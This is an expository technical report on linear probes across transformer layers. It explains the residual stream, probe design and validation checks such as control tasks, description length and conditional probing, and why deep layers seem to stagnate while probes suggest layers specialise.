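# Linear probes across transformer layers: specialised layers and the apparent stagnation of deep ones

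## The question: do deep layers stop computing, or does their work go unseen?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same structure (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every piece of text and passes on an altered list. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those lists, without changing the model, to find out what information they contain at a given depth, such as whether a film review is favourable.

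Probing studies tend to find that different layers are useful for different tasks, but studies that measure the activations directly tend to find that the deeper layers barely change them. Both kinds of study look at the same sort of model, so it is not obvious how both can be right. The answer matters to anyone who wants to remove layers from a model or choose one to monitor.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

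A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At every layer the model holds one such vector per token, called the state (many papers write "hidden state"), and $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up material from their states in those proportions. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the arrangement that they found in all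 the models they analysed, the pre-normalisation block:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. The Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and only divides by the overall scale before applying the gain. Both versions normalise the input to attention and the MLP but leave the sum itself unchanged.

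The layer's update is $a_l + m_l$. The state at any depth is the original token vector plus every update so far, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the negative.

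### From the last state to a prediction

After the last of the $L$ layers, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 that means 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The result is one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\text{logit}_{t'}}}$$

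The final normalisation and the unembedding together form the readout. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

The last state is a sum, so the logits are nearly a sum too. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) holds the scale factor of the normalisation fixed, which lets it split the logits into one term for each attention and MLP part in the model. Every update therefore contributes directly to the prediction, though its contribution may be close to zero. A researcher can also skip the remaining layers and apply the readout to a state from the middle of the stack, which *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) presents as a natural consequence of the residual stream. From here on, "direct access" means this early use of the readout, and "indirect access" means that later layers use a state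 and pass the result on.

### What a linear probe is, and why it is linear

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool for image networks and compared it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading without disturbing the thing it measures. For a property with several possible values, the probe at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

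where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, on examples whose correct label the researcher already has. For a numerical property the softmax drops out and the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

Probes are kept linear for two reasons, even though a more powerful classifier would often score higher. First, a flexible probe can compute the answer itself from information that the model never combines. Second, the readout and every later attention and MLP part take in the state through linear maps, apart from the normalisation. If a linear probe finds a direction that separates nouns from verbs, a later layer could pick up the same distinction with a single row of weights.

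In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested how much the linear output matters. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. That network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. With some random seeds the model arranged its numbers on a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. This is decent evidence that a linear output influences the form of the states, but it only weakly supports their larger claim that the architecture makes linear structure necessary, because their theorem covers only features that some linear map already recovers.

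Normalisation affects linear probes less than one might expect. A linear probe can absorb every step except the division by the scale, because subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are both linear and the probe's bias can account for the shift. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compared probes for sentence structure on raw and normalised states. At their best layers, the probes recovered 77.6% of the links in the syntax trees from raw states and 77.4% from normalised ones. Larger differences appeared only at the deepest layers, where the raw states have very large norms.

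A low probe score may mean that the information is absent, or that the model encodes it in a way that a linear map misses but a later, nonlinear MLP might still use. A high score shows that later parts of the model could use the information, but not that they do, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that the literature often conflates the two, and proposes separating the formation of a representation (from input to state) from its use (from state to output). Probes give evidence about formation, but showing use requires an intervention that changes the state and observes the effect on the output.

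### The puzzle

In the image networks of 2016, probes almost always did better at deeper layers. Alain and Bengio put probes after each of the sixteen blocks of ResNet-50, and the error in naming the object fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Language models behave differently. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports 42 pairings of a model with a task, some of them with models that are not transformers. In all 42 the probe did best before the last layer, and in 35 the best layer was between one-third and two-thirds of the way through the model. The pattern also depends on the property being probed. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probes for sentiment peak in the middle layers and then decline, while those for places and dates level off around halfway. The idea that layers specialise comes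 from results like these.

Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, updates in the second half are small relative to the state and point partly in the state's existing direction. In this report, "stagnation" refers to this observation. The direction of an update matters as much as its size. If an update lay exactly along the state, so that $h_{l+1} = c\,h_l$ for some positive $c$, RMSNorm would divide out the $c$, and the next layer and the readout would receive the same input as without the update.

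The two findings are partly compatible. If a model finished its computation by mid-depth, its later updates would be small and probe accuracy would peak early. But accuracy should then stay level after the peak, and for sentiment it falls. Something in the late layers is therefore changing what a linear probe can recover, even though the updates there are small.

### Two explanations, and a third

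One explanation for the apparent stagnation is that deep layers encode little that is new. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the input; it can only pass on or lose what the previous layer had. This applies to the network's activity as a whole, but a single token's state can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens. A layer can also make information easier for a linear probe to read by turning a nonlinear encoding into a linear one. If this explanation is right, deep layers do little of either.

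The rival account is that deep layers do encode new information, but in directions that the output barely uses. The 2026 paper *Capacity without Access* poses the question as a choice between these two accounts. Two findings give some reason to take the second seriously. Elhage and colleagues found that the token embeddings and unembeddings of several models mostly involve a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the residual stream free for other information. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), probes could extract the correct output token from small models that still got the task wrong more than half the time. But some of those probes also scored well on untrained models with random weights, so part of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' comes from the probes themselves.

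Another possibility is that layers pass information to later layers in directions that the readout ignores. A later layer could use this information to compute a result that the readout does detect. The information would then look unused at layer 40 even though the prediction depends on it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) allows for this, noting that a concept may need a nonlinear transformation before it aligns with the unembedding. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), a trained linear map recovered stored facts at earlier depths than the model's own readout did, at every load tested in small models with 192-dimensional states. This is consistent with later layers converting the facts into a form that the readout can detect, but it doesn't prove that they do, because they might have retrieved the facts afresh without using the earlier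 copy.

### Capacity and accessibility in a three-number state

The terms capacity and accessibility help distinguish these explanations. Capacity is how much distinguishable information a layer's states hold, whether or not it affects the output. Accessibility is how much of that information lies in directions that the readout turns into differences between tokens.

A toy model has a state of three numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The texts fall into two classes, with state $(2, +1, 1)$ in one and $(2, -1, 1)$ in the other, so the second coordinate separates them perfectly. The unembedding rows are $(1, 0, 0)$ for token A and $(0, 0, 1)$ for token B, and both put zero weight on that coordinate.

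A linear probe with weights $(0, 1, 0)$ scores 100%, because it gives a positive number for one class and a negative number for the other. For the readout, RMSNorm divides both states by the same scale, $\sqrt{(4+1+1)/3} \approx 1.41$. In both classes, the logits are therefore 1.41 for A and 0.71 for B, and token A gets a probability of 67%. The state has full capacity for the class (one bit) but no accessibility.

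Suppose an added layer takes the normalised second coordinate, doubles it and adds the result to the first coordinate. Token A now gets 76% in one class and 38% in the other, so the model's preferred token differs between the classes. The earlier state is unchanged and the readout still gives the second coordinate zero weight, so the class affects the prediction only through the added layer.

The choice of +1 and −1 matters because it gives the two states the same length. With 0 and 3, the lengths would differ, RMSNorm would divide the states by different amounts, and token A would get 68% in one class and 61% in the other, despite the zero weight. With LayerNorm, the class would affect the output even with +1 and −1, because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the three numbers, which is about 0.47 in the first class and 1.25 in the second. Token A would then get 89% in the first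 class and 69% in the second. Real models also change their output through normalisation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the unembedding of GPT-2 Small almost ignores about a dozen of the state's 768 directions, and that certain units in the last MLP write almost exclusively to those directions. These units lengthen the state, so the final normalisation shrinks all the logits, and the model becomes less confident while its ranking of the tokens hardly changes.

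Real unembeddings also seldom have an exact zero, and a direction with a small weight can still have a large effect on predictions. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the last state of ten models along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Compared with random changes of equal length, these changes moved the logits less but the predicted probabilities several times as much. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, so a slight shift between their logits can change which one the model predicts, whereas a large shift among thousands of implausible tokens has no real effect. The definition of accessibility therefore uses differences between tokens rather than the total distance the logits move, which would be easier to compute but would rank these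 directions last.

### The order of work

Choosing between the explanations takes several kinds of measurement, each building on the one before. The first is probing every layer, which requires checking whether a score reflects the model or the probe, and how much specialisation such scores can establish. The second is measuring the size and direction of the updates, which may be relatively small partly because the sum they are added to keeps growing. Testing whether anything depends on a layer requires removing layers and seeing what breaks. Capacity and accessibility then each need a measure that works for states with thousands of coordinates. Only with those measures can an experiment distinguish missing information from information that the readout fails to pick up, and assess what is left for the deep layers to do.

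## Training a probe at every layer and checking that it can be trusted

To probe every layer, a researcher runs labelled texts through the frozen model, saves the states at each layer and fits a separate linear probe to each set. Fitting the probes takes little time. Most mistakes come from earlier choices, such as which token to read or how to divide the data, and a bad choice can still produce a smooth and convincing curve of accuracy against depth.

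### The property and its labels

The labels must come from a source other than the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses the Universal Dependencies corpora, which label each word with its dictionary form (lemma) and grammatical form (inflection). "Walk" and "walked" share a lemma, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. Li and Subramani probed the same states for both, so a difference between the two curves cannot come from the texts or the model. It could still come from the number of classes, since there are thousands of lemmas and only a few inflections.

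Class sizes also affect how to interpret a probe's accuracy. If one class made up 80% of the data, a probe could score 80% by always predicting that class. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use to rank questions from simple recall to creative work. They kept 188 questions per level, so random guessing would score 16.7%. When classes are unbalanced, it is better to report macro F1 as well as accuracy, because macro F1 gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

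### The token, or an average over tokens

Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last token is the natural choice when probing for a property of the whole text, and Raimondi and Gabbrielli used it. To probe for a property of one word, Li and Subramani used the word's last fragment, because the state of an earlier fragment cannot reflect how the word ends.

The alternative is to average the states of all tokens in the text, leaving out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Averaging weakens a signal present in only one token's state. But the model also uses the last token's state to predict the next word, so a drop in probe accuracy near the top of the model may reflect preparation for that prediction. Running both versions takes little compute, and a peak that appears in only one of them probably comes from the choice of token.

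### The site within the layer

Most studies read the residual stream between layers, but probes can also be placed at several points inside a layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compared eight sites: the two normalisations, the attention output, the residual stream after attention, three points inside the MLP, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. It ran more than 144,000 probing evaluations, about 54,000 of them on language models. These were nine versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 with 1 to 12 billion parameters, tested on 24 text classification problems in 31 languages, with states averaged over tokens.

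Their baseline is the residual stream after the final layer, which they call RC2 at 100% relative depth. The gain of site $m$ at relative depth $\ell$ is the difference in test accuracy:

$$g(\ell, m) = \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(100, \mathrm{RC2})$$

They then compare three maxima:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \mathrm{RC2}), \quad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(100, m), \quad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

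The layer gain comes from moving along the residual stream, the module gain from changing the site within the last layer, and the joint gain from doing both. The joint gain can't be smaller than either of the others, because the joint search includes all their options. For Qwen3 8B, the baseline was 57.6% and the joint gain was 4.1 points. On average over the nine models, choosing the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39% of the joint gain.

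In eight of the nine models, the best site was the second normalisation, $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l)$, which is the input to the MLP. The best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in the other two families. Odonnat and colleagues therefore propose a fixed choice for language models, the second normalisation at 60% depth. It beat the baseline in every model, by 2.0 to 3.5 points, and recovered 86% of the joint gain on average. Probing the residual stream at the same depth gained at most 1.3 points, and in Llama 3 1B it lost 1.1. The fixed choice beat the baseline in 78% of model-task pairs, but did worse on average for Korean sarcasm and tweet topics.

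The 86% recovery is probably somewhat too high, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the site and depth using the same models and tasks on which they measured it. For vision models they settled on a different site, inside the final layer's MLP, so the rule does not apply to every transformer.

It is also unclear why the second normalisation does so well. The syntax study in the previous section found almost no difference between raw and normalised states at the best layers, but it did not average over whole texts. Tokens with large norms dominate an average of raw states, whereas normalising first gives tokens roughly equal weight. The scale of the input also affects a classifier with a fixed penalty, and this one had only 8 to 16 training examples per class. The first normalisation of the next layer is the rescaled residual stream, so comparing a probe there with one on the raw stream would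 show how much of the gain comes from rescaling.

The fixed choice is a sensible default for training a good classifier. A study of how layers differ should use the residual stream, because the updates add up there, and treat the second normalisation as a robustness check. In both cases the site must be the same at every layer, or the effect of changing it will look like an effect of depth.

### Dividing the data

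*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses an example to explain why high probe accuracy can mislead. Suppose "walk" appears 50 times in a corpus, usually as a verb. A random split puts some occurrences in the training set and some in the test set. The probe can then learn to recognise "walk" and label it a verb without using any information the model encodes about the sentence.

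The remedy is to put each word in either the training set or the test set, so that every test word is new to the probe. Inflected forms of a word should stay together, since the states of "walk" and "walks" are likely to be similar. Balancing the labels doesn't prevent overlap. Li and Subramani split their data 70–10–20 into training, validation and test sets with equal proportions of each inflection, which still allows the same word to appear in both training and test sets. They found higher accuracy for more frequent forms. Memorisation could explain this, but the model may also represent frequent words better.

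A word-disjoint split is impossible when the label is the word itself. A lemma probe has no output for a lemma absent from its training data, so one can only hold out particular forms, for example by training on "walked" and testing on "walks". For labels that apply to whole texts, the equivalent of a word-disjoint split is to keep all passages from one document in either the training set or the test set.

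### One ridge probe per layer

Ridge regression is a convenient linear probe because it needs no iterative training. For $m$ training examples, states of $d$ numbers and $c$ classes, the weights are

$$W = (X^\top X + kI)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

- $X$ is an $m \times d$ matrix with one state per row.
- $Y$ is an $m \times c$ matrix with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere.
- $X^\top Y$ measures how strongly each coordinate of the state goes with each class.
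- $X^\top X$ measures how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse corrects for overlap, so that two coordinates with the same information do not count twice.
- $k$ is a positive number that sets the penalty on large weights, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so $kI$ adds $k$ to each diagonal entry of $X^\top X$.

These weights minimise $\|XW - Y\|^2 + k\|W\|^2$, the squared error plus the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(X^\top X + kI)W = X^\top Y$, and multiplying by the inverse gives the formula. Subtracting the training means from $X$ and $Y$ beforehand replaces the bias term. The probe classifies a new state by multiplying it by $W$ and picking the class with the largest result.

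The penalty is necessary because, with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights typically fit the training labels perfectly. Adding $kI$ makes the matrix invertible and shrinks the weights. Along a principal direction of the training states with sum of squares $s^2$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised weight by $s^2/(s^2 + k)$.

Because of this factor, the same $k$ can penalise some layers more than others. If $s^2 = k$, the penalty halves the weight. If a deeper layer has the same arrangement of states at twice the length, $s^2$ is four times as large and the factor rises to 0.8, so the same $k$ is a weaker penalty there. Li and Subramani set $k$ to 0.01 at every layer, but a fixed value gives a fair comparison only if the states have a similar scale throughout. One solution is to standardise every coordinate first, using means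 and standard deviations from the training set. Another is to use validation data to choose $k$ from the same wide list of values at each layer, which keeps the regularisation rule the same even if the chosen values differ.

The inverse does not involve $Y$, so once it has been computed for a layer and a value of $k$, trying another property takes only a matrix multiplication, as does the control task described below. Raimondi and Gabbrielli, as well as Odonnat and colleagues, used logistic regression, which is slower but gives probabilities, which some of the checks require.

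### How uncertain the scores are

If a probe answers 90% of 1,128 questions correctly, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1128}$, or 0.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points. Raimondi and Gabbrielli define the onset of a property as the first layer where accuracy reaches 90%. Where accuracy changes little from layer to layer, an error of that size could move the onset by several layers.

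Comparing two layers requires a different calculation because both probes are tested on the same items. The comparison depends on how often one probe is right where the other is wrong. If the items are words, the resampling should draw whole sentences or documents, since neighbouring words are not independent.

Random starting weights are another source of noise in probe results. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained part-of-speech probes on the two layers of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. With one random seed, the probes scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, they scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the ranking. Ridge regression has no random seed, but its results still vary with how the data is split.

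The best layer's score is biased upwards, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance. Researchers should choose the layer using validation data and report its score on the test set.

### Was the property already in the word?

A good test score on new words doesn't show what the layers contributed. The simplest check is to train the same probe on $h_0$, the token vector before any layer has run. That probe can do well without context, because a word like "quickly" is almost always an adverb. If the probe at layer 20 scores no better than the one on $h_0$, its score gives no reason to think that the layers computed the property.

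A probe on the initial vectors is a useless baseline when the probe reads the last token of a text, because that token is often a question mark, whose initial vector contains almost nothing about the question. Raimondi and Gabbrielli instead trained classifiers on the question text alone. Weighted word counts reached 73% accuracy, well above the 16.7% expected from guessing, presumably because words like "define" and "design" indicate the question's level. Their probes reached about 90%, so the model's states provide information beyond word counts. However, the questions came from two datasets, and if some levels come mostly from one of them, a probe could score higher by recognising the source.

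Even untrained layers can beat the initial vectors. A layer with random weights still mixes in information from neighbouring words, and a trained probe can exploit the mixture. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices and repeated seven probing tasks. Four of the results, as accuracies in percent, were:

| Task | Word vectors only | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
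|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Type of named entity | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Relation between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 |

The untrained layer accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the word vectors for parts of speech and relations, but only about one-sixth for types of phrase, where most of the improvement comes from training. Without this baseline, the jump from 55.8% to 75.2% would look like the strongest evidence of learning in the table. A write-up should specify exactly what was randomised, because randomising the word vectors as well gives a weaker baseline.

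### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every distinct word in the corpus a random part-of-speech tag, so that every occurrence of "dog", for example, might be labelled a preposition. The tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

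On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe memorises random tags so well that its 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer, while Hewitt and Liang compare it to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

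Selectivity can also guide the design of the probe. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, so that it uses at most ten directions of the state, raised selectivity to 33.0 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.2 points. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input or the hidden layers during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably raise selectivity.

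Comparing layers by selectivity is harder. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part of speech were more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on its second (31.4 points against 26.0). Control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so the second layer was more selective only because its probe did worse on the control task. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe is less able to use it as a shortcut. This explanation is plausible, but the higher selectivity doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Where word identity becomes harder to read with depth, as Li and Subramani found, selectivity can rise even if the probe reads the property itself no better or slightly worse.

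Two papers object to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best possible solution and the task hardly resembles language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.5% on random tags. This would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that random labels make the task independent of the states, which fails because the states contain the word identities a probe needs to look up the labels.

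These objections are a reason to interpret selectivity narrowly, as a measure of one shortcut. Shortcuts vary between datasets, and the control should match those in the data being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gave every position a fixed random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled version, which is good evidence that they detect more than position. Shuffling Bloom levels within each source dataset would similarly test whether a probe detects more than the source.

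A control task assigns each word a random tag, which a probe cannot predict for words it has not seen. The test words must therefore also occur in training, which rules out a word-disjoint split. The practical solution is to run two analyses, one with shared words to measure selectivity and one with new words to measure real accuracy. The second is the more direct test for shortcuts based on word identity.

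### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how much effort the probe needed. Voita and Titov measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the states, but only the sender has the labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. With 45 tags, a probe that gives every tag equal probability takes 5.49 bits per label, while one that puts 90% on the correct tag takes 0.15.

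The receiver needs the probe too, and the online version of the method handles this by training it along the way. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, both sides train a probe on them, and that probe encodes the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They retrain and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. With $K$ classes and block boundaries $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S$, the total is

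$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A short total means that the probe learned the property from few examples. The method only requires an ordinary probe and about ten rounds of training, but the probe has to output probabilities, so plain ridge regression won't do.

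Online description length distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, reached 96.3% accuracy on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. The online description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags, but description length was lower for the real tags, as it should be, in all ten.

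For ELMo, however, description length and selectivity favour different layers. Encoding the real tags takes 96 kilobits with layer 1 and 115 with layer 2, but Hewitt and Liang found layer 1 less selective. A probe can learn easily from a layer just because word identity is easy to read there, so I don't expect either measure to show which layer represents parts of speech better. It would help to test the probe on words absent from its training data, where layer 1's advantage should shrink if it comes from word identity.

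### The gap between a linear and a non-linear probe

If a small neural network recovers a property much better than a linear probe does, the layer may hold the property in a form that a linear probe misses. Li and Subramani call the network's accuracy minus the linear probe's the linear separability gap. Their network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and the gap was typically between −0.3 and 0.3. The gap can be negative if the network trains badly or if 64 units are too few to separate thousands of lemmas.

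A positive gap is ambiguous because the larger probe may have computed the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang found a probable case in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun and the linear probe seldom did. They guess that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them.

It helps to compute the same gap on the control task. For parts of speech on ELMo's first layer, replacing the linear probe with one that has a hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones, so the extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. For finding the word each word depends on, the corresponding change added 3.3 points on the real task and 10.6 on the control. Some of those 3.3 points may reflect non-linear structure in ELMo, but the control result makes it hard to say how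 many.

The two probes should also share a loss function. Li and Subramani's linear probe minimises squared error and their network minimises cross-entropy, so the gap between their results reflects both non-linearity and the difference in loss. Using logistic regression as the linear probe would remove the difference in loss, because it also minimises cross-entropy.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting the embedding baseline from a layer's accuracy can hide a real contribution. A layer might add information from context while losing some information about the word, and end up with the same score as before. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by giving the probe both states at once. In terms of accuracy, the contribution of layer $l$ beyond an earlier layer $j$ is

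$$\Delta = \mathrm{acc}([h_j ; h_l]) - \mathrm{acc}([h_j ; 0])$$

where $[h_j ; h_l]$ is the two vectors placed end to end. The zeros in the second term keep both probes the same size. Setting $j = 0$ asks what a layer adds beyond the word.

In a transformer the difference has a simple meaning. Since $h_l$ is $h_j$ plus the updates in between, a linear probe can separate the two parts:

$$W_1 h_j + W_2 h_l = (W_1 + W_2)\,h_j + W_2\,(h_l - h_j)$$

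So conditional probing tests whether the updates between the two layers help to predict the property when the earlier state is already available. This makes it the most useful check for the puzzle about deep layers, where the updates are small and ordinary probes on neighbouring layers have nearly the same accuracy. The pair has twice as many coordinates as a single state, so with little data the probe can overfit and $\Delta$ can be negative. $k$ should be chosen on validation data, separately for the pair and for the baseline.

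### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. A researcher probes a 24-layer model for parts of speech and tests the probes on 2,000 words that also occur in the training set. All figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

| Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.1 | 78.0 | 16.1 | 88.0 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 61.5 | 32.3 | 88.0 |
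| 16 | 92.0 | 58.9 | 33.1 | 88.0 |
| 22 | 87.5 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 88.0 |

Layer 4 has the highest accuracy, but it leads layer 10 by only 0.3 points, or 6 words out of 2,000. If 48 words are right only at layer 4 and 42 only at layer 10, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{90}/2000$, or 0.5 points, so the two layers are effectively tied. The probe at layer 10 has far less opportunity to memorise, and it beats the embedding baseline by 5.8 points. Layer 10's result is therefore the best supported of the four, although a word-disjoint test should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

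Choosing by selectivity alone would pick layer 22, which scores below the embedding baseline and has high selectivity only because word identity has become hard to read. The layer may still add information about parts of speech, which a probe on $[h_0 ; h_{22}]$ can test. If that probe reached 91%, the updates up to layer 22 would contribute 3 points beyond the 88% that the word alone provides. If it stayed at 88%, there would be no sign that a linear probe can get anything about parts of speech from layer 22 that it can't get from the word.

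## Reading specialisation from probe results across depth

Training a probe at every layer produces a curve of accuracy against depth. Researchers infer specialisation by comparing the curves for different properties. If one peaks early and another late, the early and late layers seem to do different jobs. Alain and Bengio could not make this comparison in their image networks, because every probe predicted the object in the picture, as the network itself did. With a language model, researchers can probe for many properties, such as grammar, word identity and facts. The curves rise, fall or stay flat, and each shape has more than one possible cause.

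### The order of tasks in BERT

The best-known comparison concerns BERT, an encoder language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so its attention covers the tokens before and after a word. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed it for the tasks that older language software carried out one after another. The layers responsible for each task followed the same order: parts of speech, sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference, which links a word like "she" to the person it refers to.

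This order does not come from comparing the peaks of separate probes. The classifier received a weighted mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ and learned the weights during training. Tenney and colleagues' conference poster gives two ways to summarise the result for a task $\tau$:

$$E_s[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell s_\tau^{(\ell)}}, \qquad E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

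The centre of gravity uses $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$, the weight that the classifier gives to layer $\ell$. The expected layer uses $\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}$, the gain in score from adding layer $\ell$ to the mix.

The expected layer and the centre of gravity can give different task orders. Suppose that in a four-layer model the score for parts of speech is 80 with layer 0 alone, then 90, 94, 95 and 95 as layers 1 to 4 are added to the mix. The gains are 10, 4, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is $(1 \times 10 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/15 = 1.4$. If all five layers carry the property and the classifier weights them equally, the centre of gravity is 2. For coreference, suppose the scores are 50, 52, 75, 75 and 75, and the classifier splits its weight equally between layers 1 and 2. The expected layer is then 1.9 and the centre of gravity is 1.5. Coreference therefore comes after parts of speech by the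 expected layer, but before them by the centre of gravity.

The expected layer shows where the score improves on the plain word vectors. The centre of gravity shows which layers the classifier relies on, including any that only carry the property forward. An order of properties is more convincing when both measures show it, but both are averages. On individual sentences, Tenney and colleagues found that BERT often used higher-level information to revise lower-level predictions. A word's predicted part of speech might therefore change after its role in the sentence has been identified. This could not happen if each group of layers completed one task and passed on the result.

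Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, question whether depth is a good way to explain BERT at all. Their probe, GridLoc, also takes into account token positions, training rounds and random seeds, and detected regularities stronger than the order of the layers. Changing the seed alone can change a fine-grained ranking of layers, as it did for ELMo's two layers in Voita and Titov's experiment.

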